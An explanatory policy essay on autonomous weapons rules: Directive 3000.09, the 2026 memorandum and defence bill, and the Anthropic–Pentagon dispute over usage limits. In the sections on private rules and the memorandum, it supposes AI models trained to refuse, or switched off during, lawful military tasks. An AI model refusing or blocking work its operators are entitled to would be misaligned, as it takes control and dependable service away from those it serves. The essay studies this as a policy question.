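| ICRC | Negotiations on a binding treaty in 2027, with its two additions |

The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument. The group will then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the weakened outcome to Russia's opposition. It lists Israel, the United States and Russia among the arms producers that opposed binding rules on a short timetable. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse". Switzerland, whose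 ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called it a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty.

Both reactions are fair. The group must now write an instrument, whereas before it could only propose elements of one. But its members could spend two years on the wording and then fail to agree on whether the instrument is legally binding. States that dislike a clause also have a reason to weaken it now, in case the instrument does become binding.

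Even a protocol would bind only the states that joined it. Supporters could therefore write a treaty elsewhere without the opponents, as happened with anti-personnel mines in 1997. They could then include the ban on targeting people, since no one could veto it. The mine treaty made those weapons disreputable in much of the world, although the United States, Russia and China never joined. But Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have recently left it because they fear a Russian attack, and the same fear would make them reluctant to give up autonomous weapons that Russia kept.

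## Who sets the limit: governments, legislatures and AI developers

The Geneva talks leave each government to set its own limits for at least two more years. The United States is one of the few countries that have published detailed rules, in Pentagon Directive 3000.09. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, and a Senate committee voted to put much of it into law. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had already tried to set its own limits, and the Pentagon had responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk.

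### Directive 3000.09, step by step

Suppose the US Army wants to buy the drone that circles for six hours and dives into the first enemy radar truck it recognises. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) applies because the drone is a weapon with some autonomy. The directive does not cover mines, cyber weapons, unarmed aircraft or software that is not a weapon system, such as a program that lists targets for officers to approve.

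Officials then have to classify the drone. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a particular model. The captain who launches this drone selects only a type of truck, so the drone is autonomous.

Weapons of both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". A 2018 US government paper called it a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons and even between functions of the same weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but don't have to control it manually. The captain could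 make all of these decisions before launch, by setting a time limit and choosing a valley without civilians. If the drone can't complete its attack within the time and area she intended, it must break off or ask an operator for input.

An autonomous weapon like this one also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development starts: the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to anything that is not a target, and that the army has planned realistic tests. The weapon needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. By then the tests must have covered likely enemy countermeasures, lawyers must have finished their review, and engineers must have shown that they can reprogram the weapon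 quickly if it does something unintended. If a later version's algorithms, targets or surroundings "substantially differ" from the approved ones, the review starts again.

The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from senior review, though not from ordinary testing and legal review.

| Weapon or program | Status under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a tank a soldier has picked out | Semi-autonomous | Exempt |
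| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles while the crew supervises | Autonomous, defending people against objects | Exempt |
| Supervised gun that protects an uncrewed ship from drones | Autonomous, defending a deployed vessel against objects | Exempt |
| Drone that hunts radar trucks | Autonomous | Required |
| Gun that fires at people who approach a base | Autonomous, with people as targets | Required |
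| Program that lists targets for approval | Not a weapon system | Directive does not apply |

The drone would still need the review if the captain promised to use it only against four trucks that scouts had already seen, because the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons does not cover any weapon that has an autonomous mode. The Geneva text is unclear about a similar case.

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review. The army must still test the weapon and allow for human judgment, but senior officials no longer check that it has done so. Under the 2026 defence act, the Pentagon must notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days, stating the reason, the weapon covered and the expected duration. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that the Pentagon doesn't have to notify Congress again if the waiver lasts longer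 than expected.

### Why a human in the loop is not required

Many people believe the directive requires a person to approve each attack, and the Pentagon has encouraged this belief. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an unnamed defence official cites the directive to claim that a person "has always been in the loop" whenever the military has used autonomous systems.

The directive contains no such rule. Officials can use the senior review to approve weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The official quoted by NOTUS may have been describing practice, and perhaps a person has approved every American strike so far, but the Pentagon could change that practice without revising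 the directive.

The directive comes closer to requiring a human on the loop. It incorporates the department's ethical principles for AI, which call for the ability to deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. But the directive doesn't require a working radio link throughout the flight, so a drone that switches itself off when it leaves its area might comply.

### The order to rewrite it

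The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of defence 90 days from 5 June, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. By early December there was no public report of a new version. The Pentagon must tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days, but the committees don't have to publish what they learn.

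Nobody outside the government can therefore say what the revision changes, but the memorandum gives some indication. It tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and ensure that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". That definition covers an operator who can cancel a weapon's dive, and arguably also an engineer who studies the wreckage the next day and retrains the model. The memorandum stresses the chain of command but never mentions human judgment, the central requirement of the existing directive.

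The memorandum also cancelled President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and the accompanying guidance. That guidance had required agencies to keep people in the loop for actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions.

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and former marine, objected to the pace. In his letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker reviews could lead to American weapons killing American troops. He added that if a hastily fielded weapon killed civilians in an allied country, that country might close its bases to US forces, so an enemy would have a reason to trick the weapon into killing them. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less worried, because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons. That is a good reason to expect care about friendly fire, but a weaker reason to expect care about foreign civilians, whose deaths harm the army less.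 Hegseth's AI strategy, issued in January, stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

It is also hard to judge how well the existing reviews work. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have been reviewed under it.

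### The 2027 defence bill

A secretary of defence can rewrite a directive but not a law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the 2027 defence bill that would put the review process into law and add to it. Under the additions listed in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), commanders and operators would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Weapons would need human supervision, a way to stop an attack, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses. The draft would also prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, which goes further than the policy statement Congress adopted in 2024, but it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons.

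In *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) write that the provision would override the memorandum by blocking the removal of people from the kill chain. That seems too strong, because the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has never required anyone to approve a particular attack. "Ultimate human responsibility" also doesn't require the person who answers for an attack to choose its target. The army could hold the captain responsible for everything the drone does in six hours without giving her any more control over it.

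The requirements for supervision and manual control would matter more. Read strictly, they would rule out a drone that keeps searching for targets after jamming has cut its link, a drone the current directive allows. The Pentagon would probably argue that a timer counts as a way to stop an attack.

The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. It would give the department a year to update its policy and require procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and terminates each use of force. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate draft doesn't mention the waiver, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still skip the senior review.

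The two chambers must agree on a single text before any of this becomes law. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging them to include such limits. The Pentagon is already planning a new headquarters for drone warfare, which should begin operating by October 2027, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The memo says the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass the legislation the planners want.

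Britain's published policy sounds stricter, but it would probably let a British captain launch the radar-hunting drone on much the same terms as an American captain. The British defence ministry wants "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement", according to a summary by The Cove, an Australian Army website. In its 2022 policy paper, the ministry accepts that people can exercise this control by setting a weapon's operating limits beforehand, as well as by supervising it live. The main difference is that Britain has said it opposes weapons that lack such human involvement, whereas the American directive rules out no category of weapon.

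### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 Anthropic signed an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million (Wei and Shu, *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, 2026). Military users could already access Claude through Palantir. Anthropic's terms restricted some uses, and the Pentagon accepted the restrictions for a while.

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions against the Pentagon using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It did not object to the use of Claude in Maven, where people formally approve the targets.

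On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. The government normally applies this label to suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage or spying. Formal notice followed in early March. By then the United States had attacked Iran, and O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that American forces used Claude on the first day of the war.

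Anthropic sued on 9 March. The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so two courts heard the dispute, and they reached opposite results. In August a federal court in California struck down one designation as unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, when the latest available reports were published.

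### The case for each side

In a statement the day before the designation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to run them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability.

Plenty of evidence supports his claim about reliability. Language models often changed their answers when researchers repeated a question in the nuclear benchmark, and recognition models can fail in snow. A developer also knows things about its model that a buyer may not discover until the model fails. It can state the model's limits without taking command of the military, just as an aircraft manufacturer can state the speed at which a wing may break.

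Anthropic also had reason to think that "lawful" was a weak limit. No American law forbids autonomous weapons, and the government can rewrite its main policy on them in 90 days. A company that accepts any lawful use therefore also accepts whatever future rules allow. The Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought its software elsewhere, but it went much further by designating the company a risk.

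The government's first argument for setting the limit is that it is accountable. Voters can remove a president, Congress can cut off money and a court martial can try an officer, but the public cannot vote out the chief executive of a software company. If one supplier may forbid the use of its models in autonomous weapons because it thinks such weapons unsafe, another may forbid their use in defending an ally because its owner dislikes the war. A handful of companies make the best models, so their private rules could together amount to a defence policy that no elected official approved.

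Private rules would also be hard to apply in a battle. Suppose forty missiles are approaching a base, and a program built on Claude assigns interceptors to them faster than any officer could. Some of the targets may turn out to be piloted aircraft. The contract could be read in different ways on whether this is a fully autonomous weapon, and the base commander can't wait for the supplier's lawyers to interpret it. She also can't easily tell whether the supplier has trained the model to refuse, or will change it in the next update.

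These arguments are mostly about different questions. Whether a model is reliable enough for a task is a factual question that tests could settle. The government's argument is about who decides once the results are known. Anthropic could be right that Claude should not run a weapon, and the Pentagon could also be right that public officials should make the final decision.

The government's claim of elected authority would be stronger if Congress had made the "any lawful use" rule. One department ordered it, and senators from both parties have since asked for tighter limits. The government's argument is also much stronger against a supplier that could switch off a model during an operation than against one that declines to sell it for a particular purpose.

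Another weakness is that Anthropic's restriction depends on whether a person approves the attack, however carelessly. It would forbid Claude from guiding a drone over an empty desert, but permit it to help produce a thousand targets a day for officers with seconds to check each one. The attack on the school in Minab fell within what the restriction permits.

### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the designation and published parts of the contract. The contract allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require human control, so this clause excludes very little by itself.

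OpenAI gets more protection by running the models in the cloud with its own safety systems instead of installing them on drones. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot use a model in a data centre. But a cloud model could choose targets for drones whose links work, and CSIS would count such software as part of a weapon.

The other large suppliers accepted similar terms. Axios reported in February that xAI had agreed to allow all lawful uses of its models on classified systems. Google, which a year earlier had dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons, reached an agreement in April, according to The Information. Its contract reportedly states that the models should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations. In May the Pentagon announced agreements for classified networks with several companies, including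 Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

The June memorandum then turned the Pentagon's position into a general rule. Agencies must ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which missions depend, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. The clause came during the feud with Anthropic, as The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* notes. It arguably also covers OpenAI's safety systems, if they can block a request. It might even cover a refusal that a developer has trained into a model, though the memorandum doesn't mention refusals. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with exceptions of up to a year.

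### Decision sovereignty

According to a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, the government is buying technology that other people designed and that it could not build for itself, and it "cannot easily walk away". This dependence puts at risk what Wei and Shu call decision sovereignty, a state's ability to keep authority over decisions that rely on a company's model. They divide it into six parts, and the last column of the table gives examples of how a supplier might weaken each one.

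| Part | What the state should control | How a supplier could interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which outputs may inform which actions | Forbid a use in its terms |
| Routing | Which model does a task, and what replaces it if it fails | Build tools that work only with its own model |
| Version | When to upgrade or go back | Release an update that changes the advice overnight |
| Constraint | What the system refuses, and which cases go to a superior | Train the model to refuse |
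| Audit | Records of what the system did and why | Keep the records to itself |
| Action | Final approval | Sell a system whose output triggers an attack directly |

Anthropic's restrictions affected policy and perhaps constraint, but gave the company no power to approve or order a strike. Wei and Shu argue more broadly that an officer in the loop can still have little authority if a supplier has determined which options appear on the screen.

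Their remedy is to treat models as replaceable parts. The army would own the software around the model, and that software would check each output against the army's rules, record it and send it to a person for approval. If a company withdrew its model or changed its terms, the army would switch to another model.

This is good advice for buying software, but replacing a model takes a lot of testing. Two models can give different advice in the same crisis, as GPT-5.2 and Claude did in the simulated nuclear crises, so each replacement needs its own tests. If each recognition model needs about 3,000 error-free trials, keeping three interchangeable models ready would take about 9,000, and more after every update. An army that switched models during a war without these trials would depend less on its supplier, but it would be using software that nobody had tested for the task.

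Wei and Shu describe their argument as conceptual and report no experiment. They also withhold how their recommended design works because it is a trade secret, so nobody can check whether it would perform as they hope.

Decision sovereignty also concerns who decides, not how much a machine may do. A state could own all of its software and still let drones select and attack any target. Wei and Shu require human approval before any output leads to force, but a government could adopt the rest of their design without that rule.

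### What each body can check and enforce

| Body | What it can check | What it can enforce | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Secret test results, orders and strike records | Refuse to field a weapon, or discipline an officer | Can rewrite or waive its own rules |
| Congress | Notices, annual reports and testimony | Pass laws and withhold money | Depends on what the Pentagon tells it |
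| Courts | Evidence in the cases that reach them | Strike down unlawful government acts | Rarely examine weapons or individual strikes |
| Developer | The model's training and its own tests | Refuse to sell, or restrict use by contract | Often cannot see how the military uses the model |

A developer is in a poor position to police how the military uses its model in combat. On a classified network, it may not see any requests. Even if it could read them all, it would rarely know whether a truck in an image was really a radar truck. If it refuses to sell, a competitor can take the contract, as happened in February. The developer is much better placed to describe where its model fails, and the Pentagon could require every supplier to do so in writing before each sale.

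The Pentagon has information that Congress and the developers lack, but it also wants the weapon, tests it and decides whether it passed. Congress is best placed to set minimum restrictions that neither a defense secretary nor a supplier can remove. It could, for example, forbid AI weapons that target people, or require a person to approve any attack in an inhabited area. The armed forces would then decide how much to delegate within those limits, and developers could still refuse to sell.

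Such a law would still depend on honest testing. The Senate draft assigns much of it to the Pentagon's operational testing office, which is partly independent of the services that buy the weapons. Liang reports that this year's Pentagon budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.
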